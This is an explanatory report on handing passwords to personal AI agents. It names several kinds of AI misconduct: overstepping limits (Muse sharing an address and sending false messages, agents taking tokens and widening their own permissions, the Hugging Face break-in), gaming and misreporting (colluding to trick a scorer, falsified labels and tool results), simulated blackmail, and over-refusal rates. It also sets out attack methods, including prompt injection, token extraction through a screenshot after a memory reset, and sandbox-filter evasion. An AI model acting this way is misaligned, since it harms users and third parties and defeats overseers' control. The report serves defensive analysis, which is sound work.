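Ahmed and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of phishing cases without a leak and the share of genuine cases in which the agent went ahead. They count both because an agent that never logs in leaks no passwords but also does none of the work Ines gave it access to do. An agent that always refuses scores 50%, the same as one that decides by coin flip. Opus 4.8 leaked almost nothing in the autonomous setting but scored only 54.9% because it submitted a form in so few genuine cases.

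That score is somewhat harsh, because the benchmark counts it as a refusal when an agent that only has to sort the mail finds a message about a bill and tells the user about it. That is arguably the right thing to do, and many users would prefer it for a bank account. But refusing is a poor result when the user did ask for the login. After users in the directed setting told GPT-5-mini to check the address first, its leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. In some of those runs the agent had no official address for comparison, so it could do little except stop if it was being cautious. If an agent stops too often, Ines will log in herself, possibly through the same fake link, or switch to an agent that asks fewer questions.

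A phishing message can also coincide with a real task. Ines may get a fake email about her electricity bill in a week when she does owe money. The benchmark tests this case in its recovery setting, where the link in the email is fake but the agent can find the right address in the vault or in an earlier genuine email. To succeed, the agent must log in at the real site without giving anything to the fake one.

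In the 672 cases where this was possible, success rates ranged from zero for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which leaked secrets in another 10.4%. GPT-5-mini succeeded more often when the vault contained the full login address (38.1%) than when it had to find the domain in old mail (17.3%). A rule telling the agent to reach each account only through its official domain raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate from 2.2% to 34.4%, but it helped only three of the seven models. The success rate again somewhat understates how well Opus 4.8 did, because it flagged the problem in 722 of the full 768 cases, so the user would at least have known that something needed attention. GPT-5.6-luna ignored the message in 376 of the 768.

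### Whether people would do better

People fall for phishing too, and some defenders of agents argue that a good agent may fall for it less often. Ahmed and colleagues tested no people on the same pages, so their leak rates can't show whether this is true. The directed setting does allow a partial comparison, because the user there has already accepted the false address and told the agent to log in. Without an agent, that user would probably have typed the password. Sonnet 5 withheld it about 80% of the time, so it would have protected most of these users from their own mistake.

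The autonomous setting is less favorable. A user who only wanted sorted mail might have deleted the fake message or never opened it, so the agent can cause a leak that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The two Claude models leaked secrets in response to 1.8% of phishing messages, and may well do better than a tired person at the end of the day. The two small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) very probably don't, since they leaked in response to about 40%.

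Agents and people also miss different things. Ines may be unable to spot a foreign letter that looks exactly like an "x", but Sonnet 5 never leaked to a look-alike domain in the directed setting. Browsers commonly mark an unencrypted page as "not secure". Many people would notice this warning, but the agents mostly disregarded it. A fair comparison would send the same messages to people and agents and count losses per message received, because an agent that reads all of Ines's mail sees lures that she would have skipped. The evidence so far reasonably supports having a strong agent check a link that Ines was about to follow anyway, but it gives much weaker support for letting the agent log in unprompted.

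### Add-on skills and the secrets they print

Many agents can install skills, which are packages of written instructions for the model and code for the agent to run. Skills often run on the user's computer with all of the agent's privileges, so a weather forecast skill may be able to read the file where the agent stores its keys.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. The researchers searched these 17,022 skills for signs of credential handling and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Three of the researchers then compared what each flagged skill did with what its description promised. They confirmed that 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, with 1,708 separate issues. Of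 these skills, 437 leaked through negligence and 83 were malicious.

One malicious skill offered weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to the attacker's server. The user had chosen to install the skill, and its code sent the secret out directly, so the conversation with the agent could look normal. The sign of the theft was a network connection that a weather forecast doesn't need, which few users would check for.

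A scan of the code alone will miss many of these skills. In 76.3% of the affected skills, reviewers had to read the instructions and the code together to find the leak. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function. This looks harmless unless the reviewer also sees in the code that the function forwards the key to an undeclared address.

Logs are a less obvious route. Programmers often make a program print its internal values while they test it, and some forget to remove those lines. In ordinary software the output might stay on the programmer's screen. An agent's software captures printed output and puts it into the model's context window, so that the model can see whether the code worked. If the output includes a token, the model now has the token, and anyone who can get the model to repeat what it has seen can have it too. One skill for Google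 Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones. This kind of exposure made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that came from negligence, or 73.5%. (Counting the malicious skills' issues as well, the share is 59%.)

At first, the only sign of this kind of leak is the secret itself, in plain text in the agent's transcript, with no suspicious login or strange connection. This kind of leak also makes prompt injection more rewarding. Of the 437 negligent skills, 237 seldom or never leaked in ordinary runs but did when the researchers planted hostile text in material the skill processed. An agent that never receives the token can't repeat it, which is the main attraction of designs that keep secrets out of the model's context.

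If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on the marketplace leak credentials. By the formula above, someone who installed ten skills at random would have a 27% chance of getting at least one that leaks and a 5% chance of getting at least one that is malicious. But people don't choose skills at random, and popular ones may be safer or less safe than average. The study also applies more to people who extend their own agents than to someone who uses Muse as Meta supplies it.

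The marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, but copies of a skill are hard to remove. Developers had written credentials directly into the code of 107 skills, and after they deleted those credentials, the same ones remained in more than 50 independent copies. A leaked key therefore has to be revoked even if it has been deleted from the original code. About 72% of these cases had traces of AI coding tools in their development history. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools spread bad coding habits, but the figure is weak evidence for this unless we know how many leak-free skills AI also helped to write.

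Secrets can also leak through the chat where a user instructs the agent. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through the messaging app Telegram. They work for Okta, which sells identity systems and has a stake in the problem, but their examples are specific. One agent asked the user to type login details for X into the chat, where anyone who later got into it could read them. Another supplied a refresh token for a test Gmail account on request, then warned that the token was now exposed and that the user should revoke it.

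The worst failure happened without an attacker. Kirk and Daly told an agent running on a small model without the usual safety training to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for homemade pies. The agent put all its stored passwords and keys in the email address field. Stronger models were more careful, but they could still be tricked. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kirk and Daly played an intruder who had taken over the user's Telegram account. They persuaded the agent to display a token in a window on the user's computer, which it considered safer than showing it in the chat. Then they reset the agent's memory and asked for a screenshot, and it sent one that showed the token. If Ines controls her agent through a messaging app, her account access graph needs an arrow from that app to everything the agent can open.

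## What an agent might do with the secrets on its own

Even if no outsider compromises Ines's agent, it can misuse the access she has given it. It may misread her instructions, taking "sort out the Lisbon trip" as permission to cancel a hotel she wanted to keep. It may also overstep them to finish a task. If it needs an invoice from her employer's travel portal, it might find her work password in an old email and log in, although she connected only her private accounts. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its user did not give it and would not approve, might add a second recovery address to her mailbox so that it could get back in after she revoked its access.

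The service would see much the same request from Ines in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions can prevent a misreading. They do less against overstepping, because the agent already has some reason to think it is going too far, and nothing against an agent that is working toward something else. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, grades incidents by overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to conceal this). A misreading would score low on both. High scores are harder to interpret, because an agent may conceal its actions either to pursue another goal or just to finish the user's task.

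### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let the AI agent Muse handle the sale as an experiment. The Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) opens with his story. Muse struck a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, again without his knowledge.

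Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, had brought his wife and daughter, and he gave up after 20 minutes because nobody came out. An hour later he received an apology from Robb's account saying that Robb "got tied up". He thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, but Robb's own first message reached him 24 hours later.

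Muse impersonated Robb without stealing anything, since Robb had given it the access himself. The messages really did come from Robb's account, and Usman took that as evidence that Robb was writing them, as people normally do. He came because he believed Robb had invited him, and he waited in the belief that Robb was inside.

Much of what Muse did looks like a misreading of its permissions. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had switched on a standing permission for it to answer Marketplace messages and expected it to ask again before a visit. He had also entered his address as the pickup location, though he told the Guardian that he never gave permission to share it with buyers. An agent that may answer buyers and has a pickup address could easily conclude that it may send them the address. The messages about being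 there and being tied up are harder to excuse, because permission to answer messages doesn't include permission to answer them falsely.

Meta's David Singleton, who contacted Robb, said the company had found that in other similar reports Muse was following users' direct instructions, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026). Meta has an obvious interest in that finding, which doesn't explain what happened to Robb. If the finding is right, some users are giving Muse more permission than they realize.

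A narrower permission would have helped, such as one that let Muse negotiate but not send an address. Labeling each message as written by an assistant would also have helped, because Usman could then have asked to hear from Robb himself. Hiding a password from Muse would not have helped, because Muse didn't need one to write from Robb's account. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, whom Sataua quotes, compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". Robb's trouble came mostly from the to-do list, which didn't make clear when Muse had to ask.

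### Credentials that agents found for themselves

Overstepping is better documented, because AI companies now look for it before they release a model. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. In each replay, the new model took only the last turn of the conversation, using simulated tools. A monitoring model graded the result for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4, where grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%).

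One of Astra's flags closely resembles the case of Ines's work password. A user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked in the settings of a running service, found the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the token. A scope also does little to limit an agent that can edit it. In another case, a user wanted an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra switched on every available action in the helper's chat, code and task connections, and turned off the approval step for each.

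OpenAI attributes this behavior mainly to the model being overeager and reading instructions permissively, assuming that it may do anything nobody has explicitly forbidden. Serious flags roughly halved between the two models, but flags for credential searches became more frequent.

The same system card includes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Most of the bad behavior seems to have depended on a gap in the instructions, but in those 2 runs Astra went against a fairly plain prohibition. So telling an agent which accounts are off limits could help Ines, though an instruction is weaker than a limit that the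 service enforces.

OpenAI also ran tests that are closer to Ines's errands, in simulated email, browsing and sales applications. Ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources made mistakes likely, but every task had a safe way to finish. In half of the setups the model also had a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The results show the share of tests with each outcome:

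| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped Sol a lot but Astra only a little, probably because Astra already acted carefully in most of the situations the policy covers. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke errors, so 4.3% does not predict the rate in ordinary shopping. The failures also include both misreading and overstepping, and a model that buys the wrong thing on an ambiguous instruction may have done either.

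Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. Anthropic's system card reports that monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, again in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This is relevant to any bank that accepts an agent's word that its user has approved something.

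The two companies' rates are hard to compare. A completion is a single response from the model, and one errand may take dozens. If an errand took 50 completions and each had a 0.01% chance of going wrong, something would go wrong in about 0.5% of errands. OpenAI's 0.063% also covers only the last turn of each task.

Older models showed similar warning signs. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks and showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. Anthropic put the overall sabotage risk from that model at "very low but not negligible". But that assessment covers actions that could contribute to a catastrophe, which would not include an email that embarrasses Ines in front of her employer.

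### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking skill at OpenAI broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards off, and a number of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents found a way onto the internet, collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the platform, and used some of them to get in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11–13 and its own detection of suspicious activity to July 19.

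METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. They recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could trick it.

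For someone deciding about passwords, the agents' reasoning about credentials matters most. In METR's paraphrase, one agent noted that the board did not prohibit using certain credentials and concluded that it was free to check what they opened. The credentials' owners had not agreed to this. OpenAI describes the same permissive reading in the system card, but the consequences here were much larger. Such behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a missing protein database file and tried a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for it.

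The break-in was mostly overstepping, since the agents were still trying to pass their test. But the agents wanted a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to measure their skill, and METR also found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers", which nobody had asked them to do. An aim that begins as part of a task can evidently turn into one the user would never approve.

METR's findings have limits. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, and METR had agreed with the company to limit the investigation to seven questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators,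 attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows what capable agents may do with other people's credentials when they are stuck and unsupervised, but it is weak evidence of how often Muse or a dot would do it. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

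Most evidence that agents pursue aims unrelated to the user's task comes from simulations. Anthropic describes simulated deployments in which agents altered records or hid a change to code. In its earlier scenarios, leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, set up a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The cause is unclear, but the false labels are hard to explain as an attempt to finish the task. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks, neither model received a grade 4 flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan.

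### What the secrets add

A misaligned agent with Ines's mailbox password could act in her name without breaking in anywhere. Without her secrets, it could still lie to her or give her bad advice, but it would have to break in somewhere before it could act as her. The agents at OpenAI had to get out of an isolated environment and then find people who had been careless with their credentials.

An agent can also keep its access after the task is done. Even if Ines shares her password for a single errand, the agent can use it to set up a forwarding rule or a new recovery address, which may still work after she changes her password. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says in Sataua's article that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card, but there is "no taking back" the transactions that the agent has already seen.

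An agent could also deceive the people who trust Ines's account. Usman lost an evening to a message that Muse wrote without ill intent, but an agent that wanted money from Ines's mother could write from Ines's usual address, mention last week's dinner and give the family code word. Her mother would be relying on evidence that normally shows Ines is writing, and banks often rely on similar evidence.

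The logs would not help much either. When a thief uses a stolen password, the airline may notice an unfamiliar device or country. Ines's agent logs in from the same machine and at the same times as when it does tasks for her, such as checking her in for a flight. If it adds a forwarding rule, the rule appears among dozens of actions she asked for.

All this concerns how much harm an agent could do, but doesn't show how likely that harm is. Withholding a secret also helps only if the agent can't find it anyway. If Ines lets the agent read her notes and they include a list of her passwords, she has shared those passwords with it.

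### One fault in millions of accounts

A dishonest human assistant harms one or a few employers, but a fault in one company's agent can appear in millions of people's accounts at once. The agent usually runs on the same model, with the same instructions from its maker, for everyone it serves.

Suppose N = 3 million people use an agent, roughly Muse's weekly users some weeks after launch, and each has a yearly chance p = 0.1% that it seriously misuses their secrets. The rate is an assumption. The expected number of victims is

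N × p = 3,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000 a year

That average is the same whether or not the failures are connected, but the individual years look very different:

| How the misuse arises | Most years | A bad year | Chance of a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 2,900 to 3,100 victims | Hardly any worse | – |
| A shared fault affects 10% of users | None | 300,000 victims | 1% |
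| A shared fault affects all users | None | 3 million victims | 0.1% |

Real agents probably fail in all these ways. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that the shared faults matter, because over 90% of the agents long active on the board made the same choice when given the same opportunity. But they were talking to one another and had similar tasks, so the figure probably overstates how similarly the agents of separate households would behave.

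Ines's own risk is 0.1% in every row, so her break-even sum stays the same, but she will find it harder to get help afterwards if many other people are victims too. If she is the only victim that week, her bank can look into the case and her sister can warn the rest of the family. If 300,000 people call their banks in the same week, she will wait much longer, and if she writes to ask her sister whether a strange request is genuine, the reply may come from a second faulty agent. The difference between the rows is even larger for an employer that gives all its staff the same agent, because the whole company could be among the victims.

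A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is safe, as it is with attacks that come in waves. In the second row's scenario, the agent's maker would have no victims to report in 99 years out of 100.

### What can be said in the agents' favor

People betray trust too, and some get into other people's accounts without permission. An agent should therefore be compared with whoever would otherwise have the password. For an elderly man whose only helper is a nephew with gambling debts, the agent may well be the safer choice. But an agent may hold far more passwords than the one or two the nephew knows, it can't be sent to prison, and if it is dishonest, millions of other copies of it may be too.

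A company can also log an agent far more completely than anyone could log a person. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning before they acted, which no employer has for an employee. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, including use by outside customers. Logging and monitoring make misuse more likely to be discovered. Because copies of an agent share the same faults, the maker can correct a fault in every copy once it finds it.

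But discovery may come late, as it did in July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the break-in had ended. The record may also be wrong. Agents falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, although the cases it saw were only small tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Better logs are a good reason to expect that somebody will eventually find out what an agent did, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop it in time.

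The best reply is that the observed rates are low and, at OpenAI, falling. Only 0.063% of tasks had serious flags, and the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model behaving well because it suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

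These rates come from coding work inside an AI company, though, and they count only what a monitor caught. The monitor flagged no broader misaligned plan in 54,218 tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence. If three million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, that upper limit would mean about 1,700 such cases a week, but the real number may well be zero. An agent that was waiting for a valuable opportunity would be unlikely to reveal itself in a sample of coding tasks. The low rates are therefore much better evidence about overstepping, which monitors have often caught, than about an agent with aims of its own.

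## Letting an agent log in without showing it the password

An agent can use an account without reading the password. Ines can log in herself and hand over the browser, or another program can enter the password for the agent. The password then can't end up in the agent's transcript, and a misaligned agent can't save it for later. But once logged in, an agent that obeys an injected instruction can still misuse the account.

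The table compares five arrangements, from the weakest separation between agent and secret to the strongest. A "hijacked" agent follows an attacker's instructions, or its own aims, instead of the user's instructions.

| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | What a hijacked agent can still do | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password typed into the chat | The model, its maker's systems, anyone who later reads the chat | Log in at any time, pass the password on, change it | None |
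| Browser already logged in | The website; the agent may be able to copy the session cookie | Use every account open in that browser | A few minutes |
| Vault that fills the form | The vault, the website and, briefly, the browser | Use the account until the session ends, ask for more logins | A password manager and some approvals |
| Credential broker outside the sandbox | The broker and the service | Send any request the broker's rules allow | None if the agent's maker built it in, otherwise technical work |
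| Key in secure hardware, or split between parties | Nobody, if the key never leaves the hardware or is never put together | Ask for signatures, use the sessions they open | High; few consumer products offer the split version |

### The chat and the open browser

People type the password into the chat because it takes no preparation. The password then stays in the context window and usually in the stored conversation, so Ines can't be sure she has removed every usable copy until she changes the password.

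Ines can keep the password out of the conversation by logging in first and then letting the agent take over the browser. OpenAI's sign-in form for ChatGPT Work works this way. The agent still gets the session, and if it can run code or read files on the same machine, it may be able to copy the session cookie too. If she uses her everyday browser, the agent can also reach her email, her shopping accounts and anything else she hasn't logged out of. A separate browser profile, in which she logs in only to the airline, takes a few minutes to set up and removes most of that risk.

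### 1Password for Agents, step by step

A vault automates the login and keeps the password away from the model. 1Password (2026) launched a version for personal agents, 1Password for Agents, on October 22. As the company describes it, a login runs as follows:

1. The agent reaches a login form and asks 1Password for the credential. It identifies itself with a unique digital key.
2. Ines sees on her own device which login the agent wants and why. She approves or refuses, and if several saved logins match, she chooses one.
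3. 1Password fills the password or one-time code directly into the form.
4. Once the website accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential so that the agent can't read it or use it again.
5. The agent continues its task in the open account.

The key in the first step should keep another program from posing as Ines's agent. It can't show whether hostile text has taken control of the real agent, because the agent would still send the same request with the same key. Ines has to catch that herself, and she may have little evidence, since the reason given for the request presumably comes from the agent. Approval on her own device is still much better than a "yes" in the chat, because an agent in the cloud can't press a button on her phone. The advantage shrinks if she lets the agent operate the device she uses to approve requests.

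In the third step, an ordinary program checks the site's address, a job that models do badly. Password managers normally offer a saved login only at the address where the user saved it. In phishing tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the stronger models leaked far less when they had to compare addresses in this way. An ordinary program makes the comparison every time, however convincing the email is.

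But 1Password fills in the form in the browser that the agent is using. If the agent works in the cloud, that browser runs on a computer belonging to the agent's maker or a supplier, and the password has to be readable there for a moment before the browser sends it to the website. The promise that agents don't see passwords covers only the model. Ines still has to trust the company that runs the computer, and now the password manager as well.

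Existing 1Password customers can start with little effort, because the individual and family plans include the feature. Everyone else needs a subscription and has to move their passwords into the vault. Some integrations were also not ready at launch. Anthropic's product chief said that 1Password would "soon" complete sign-ins for Claude Duet, and 1Password described the Muse and Grok Bot integrations on its product page as rolling out over the coming days. According to the same page, how often the user has to approve access may vary by integration. If an agent asks too often, people stop reading the requests.

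In the launch announcement, 1Password's chief product officer, Aashish Tripathi, said an agent should be able to do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". According to the product page, though, an agent may still be able to see information and take actions in the account while it is signed in, and what it does there depends on the agent and the website.

### What the agent can do in an open mailbox

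Suppose Ines asks her agent to find a hotel confirmation in her mail. She approves the login, 1Password fills in the password and removes it, and the agent starts reading. One new message contains hostile instructions to search for "passport", "tax return" and "door code" and send the results to an outside address. The agent types these terms into the mailbox's search field, and the mail provider returns the results because the searches appear to come from Ines. Within a minute the attacker may have 15 years of her documents, even though 1Password worked as intended.

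Hiding a password from an agent does not limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. Ines's mailbox password scored 8 points in the account access graph, and hiding it removes only the point for the password itself. An agent logged in to her mailbox can still reset her other passwords and read one-time codes as they arrive.

Ines does gain some protection where a service asks for the password again before a sensitive change. A hijacked agent that doesn't know the password would have to send her a second request, which ought to make her suspicious. That makes it harder for the agent to lock her out or keep its access for later.

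Hiding the password can also shorten the time the account is exposed. An agent that needs an airline account for ten minutes a week could log in at any time if it had the password, and so could a thief who got the password from it. If a vault logs the agent in and the agent is logged out after each task, the account is open for about a thousandth of the week. Without the logout, this gain can disappear. If the airline keeps a session open for two weeks and the agent logs in every week, the account is always open. Even a short session doesn't protect against a malicious instruction that the agent reads during those ten minutes.

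### Credential brokers

A vault protects the password but leaves the session cookie in the agent's browser. A credential broker can keep both from the agent. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The broker runs outside the sandbox and handles every request the agent sends. This works best with APIs, where each request includes a token.

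Docker, which makes software that developers use to run programs in isolation, documents one version. When the agent sends a request, the broker checks whether it is for a known service, then determines which header (a line of technical information at the top of the request) to write and which secret to put there. The agent has only a placeholder. If Ines's agent asks her calendar for Friday's appointments, the broker recognizes the calendar's address, inserts the real token and forwards the request. If the agent prints its credentials in response to hostile text, it reveals only the placeholder, which is useless to anyone outside.

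TRM Labs' *Never give an AI agent a credential* describes the broker the company built for its own agents as a small extra component that didn't require rebuilding everything else. Its engineers assume that the sandbox will fail one day, so they think the credential should never be inside it. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) argues that brokering really works for today's agents only if the agent never holds a credential. Posta has an interest in this conclusion, since he writes on the site of agentgateway, a proxy that keeps credentials away from agents, but Chen and colleagues support his argument with their finding that some skills printed secrets into the agent's context. Few households will set up a broker, though, so most users will have one only if their agent's maker supplies it.

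The broker can also refuse some requests, because every request passes through it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, can allow an agent to read through an API while blocking it from writing. On Ines's mailbox, that restriction would stop a hijacked agent from sending mail or setting up a forwarding rule. It wouldn't stop the search for her passport, because searching only requires read access. To protect the search results, the broker also has to control where else the agent can send data.

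That is difficult to do completely. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that the filter in its own sandbox software relies on the website name that the agent's code supplies and, by default, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach a forbidden site by giving the name of a permitted one. The agent may also be able to misuse a permitted site. If it is allowed to write to Ines's online storage, it may be able to share a folder there with a stranger, and the broker detects only traffic to an approved service.

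A permitted service can sometimes send the token back to the agent, according to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Some services have a test page that returns each request exactly as it arrived, including the token that the broker inserted. Docker's broker also does not change credentials that the agent's side supplies directly, so it does not protect a key that Ines has already pasted into the chat.

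A broker that serves many people is an attractive target because it has everyone's tokens. Posta's remedy is to encrypt them and keep the master key in a separate key-management service, which uses the key on request but never releases it. Someone who copies the database then gets only unreadable data. An intruder who controls the broker's software might still be able to request tokens one at a time, but this is slower than copying a file, and the service can limit and record the requests.

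### How Meta built Muse

Muse has a broker built in. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers, and divides it into two parts.

The first part, the runtime cell, holds the agent, the user's files and all the tools the agent runs. The cell is a Linux container with its own file system and network connection. Even if the agent gains full administrator rights inside the cell, it has only an ordinary user's rights on the surrounding system. The second part contains the services that the agent must not control. One of them runs separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs for threats such as prompt injection.

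The credentials are also kept outside the cell, in their own store (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). A program called the Sentinel sits between the cell and the internet. When Muse tries to read Ines's calendar, the request goes to the Sentinel, which looks for an existing policy that allows it. If the Sentinel finds none, it asks the user, according to SiliconANGLE. If the request is allowed, the Sentinel replaces the stand-in with the real token at the edge of the network and sends the request on. Sheasha writes that the agent can't override the Sentinel.

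In its launch statement, Meta (2026) says the store also protects passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves. For purchases, the payment service Link can generate a single-use card number. This is better than hiding the real number, because a thief who steals the single-use number after the purchase can't use it.

On paper, this is much safer than putting a password in a chat. But both parts run on the same virtual machine, so an agent that broke out of the cell would be close to the credentials. Meta's promise is also more about keeping credentials from the agent than from Meta itself. The company announced a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could access the launch version.

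In the weeks before launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let a Muse agent break out of its virtual machine, according to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source cited in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). At least one could have given an ordinary user access to sensitive internal databases. Meta fixed these flaws, and Koebler notes that such a rush isn't unusual before a big launch. But the source described "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. The source may be wrong about that, but the worry is reasonable because an escape could expose other users' machines as well as Meta's own systems.

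An outside researcher later reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). The security researcher Patrick Wardle found another attack that didn't involve the virtual machine. Malware already running on a Mac could change a hidden setting in the Muse app and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used the token to make Muse report the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day, and Columbus points out that the cloud protections held. But someone who can give Muse orders doesn't need to see the stored passwords, because Muse will use them on request. Ines should therefore protect her login to the agent at least as well as she protects her mailbox.

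In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) asked Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. He received 6.8 gigabytes, including Muse's internal manuals, memory files, agent logs and some SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers. He didn't demonstrate a way out of the sandbox and couldn't establish whether the keys worked. The export shows how much private material can be in the agent's part of the machine even when the passwords are elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that a stranger could get the files, since James was the user and had asked for them. The memory files are plain text, and in Ines's case they would probably mention her family, her travel dates and her health.

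Meta pays outsiders to report such flaws. Its bounty program for Muse offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user. Koebler reports that the top amount is for an escape from the virtual machine. Meta's *Payout guidelines* allow its staff to reduce a payment for mitigating factors at their sole discretion.

The offer gives honest researchers a good reason to test Muse, and the $130,000 suggests that Meta expects some injections to get through. But the offer may not tempt a criminal. If serious misuse costs each victim $20,000, as in the break-even example, an injection that works on seven people is worth $140,000 to a thief.

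### Splitting a key

In every arrangement so far, at least one computer has the whole secret, so anyone who takes over that computer gets it. One alternative is to keep the key in a secure chip, which uses the key but never releases it. Phones often store passkeys this way. Another alternative is to split the key among several parties so that none of them has all of it. Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979.

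In a 2-of-3 scheme there are three shares, and any two of them recover the secret. Suppose the secret is 7. Ines's software picks a random number, in this case 5, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 23)

"Modulo 23" means that the count starts again at 0 after 22, like the hours on a clock. The secret is the value at x = 0. The shares are the values at the next three points:

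f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17, f(3) = 22

Ines's phone stores the first share, the agent's server the second, and a USB stick in her sister's desk the third. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the slope and follow the line back to x = 0:

| Shares used | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 17 − 12 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| First and third | (22 − 12) ÷ 2 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
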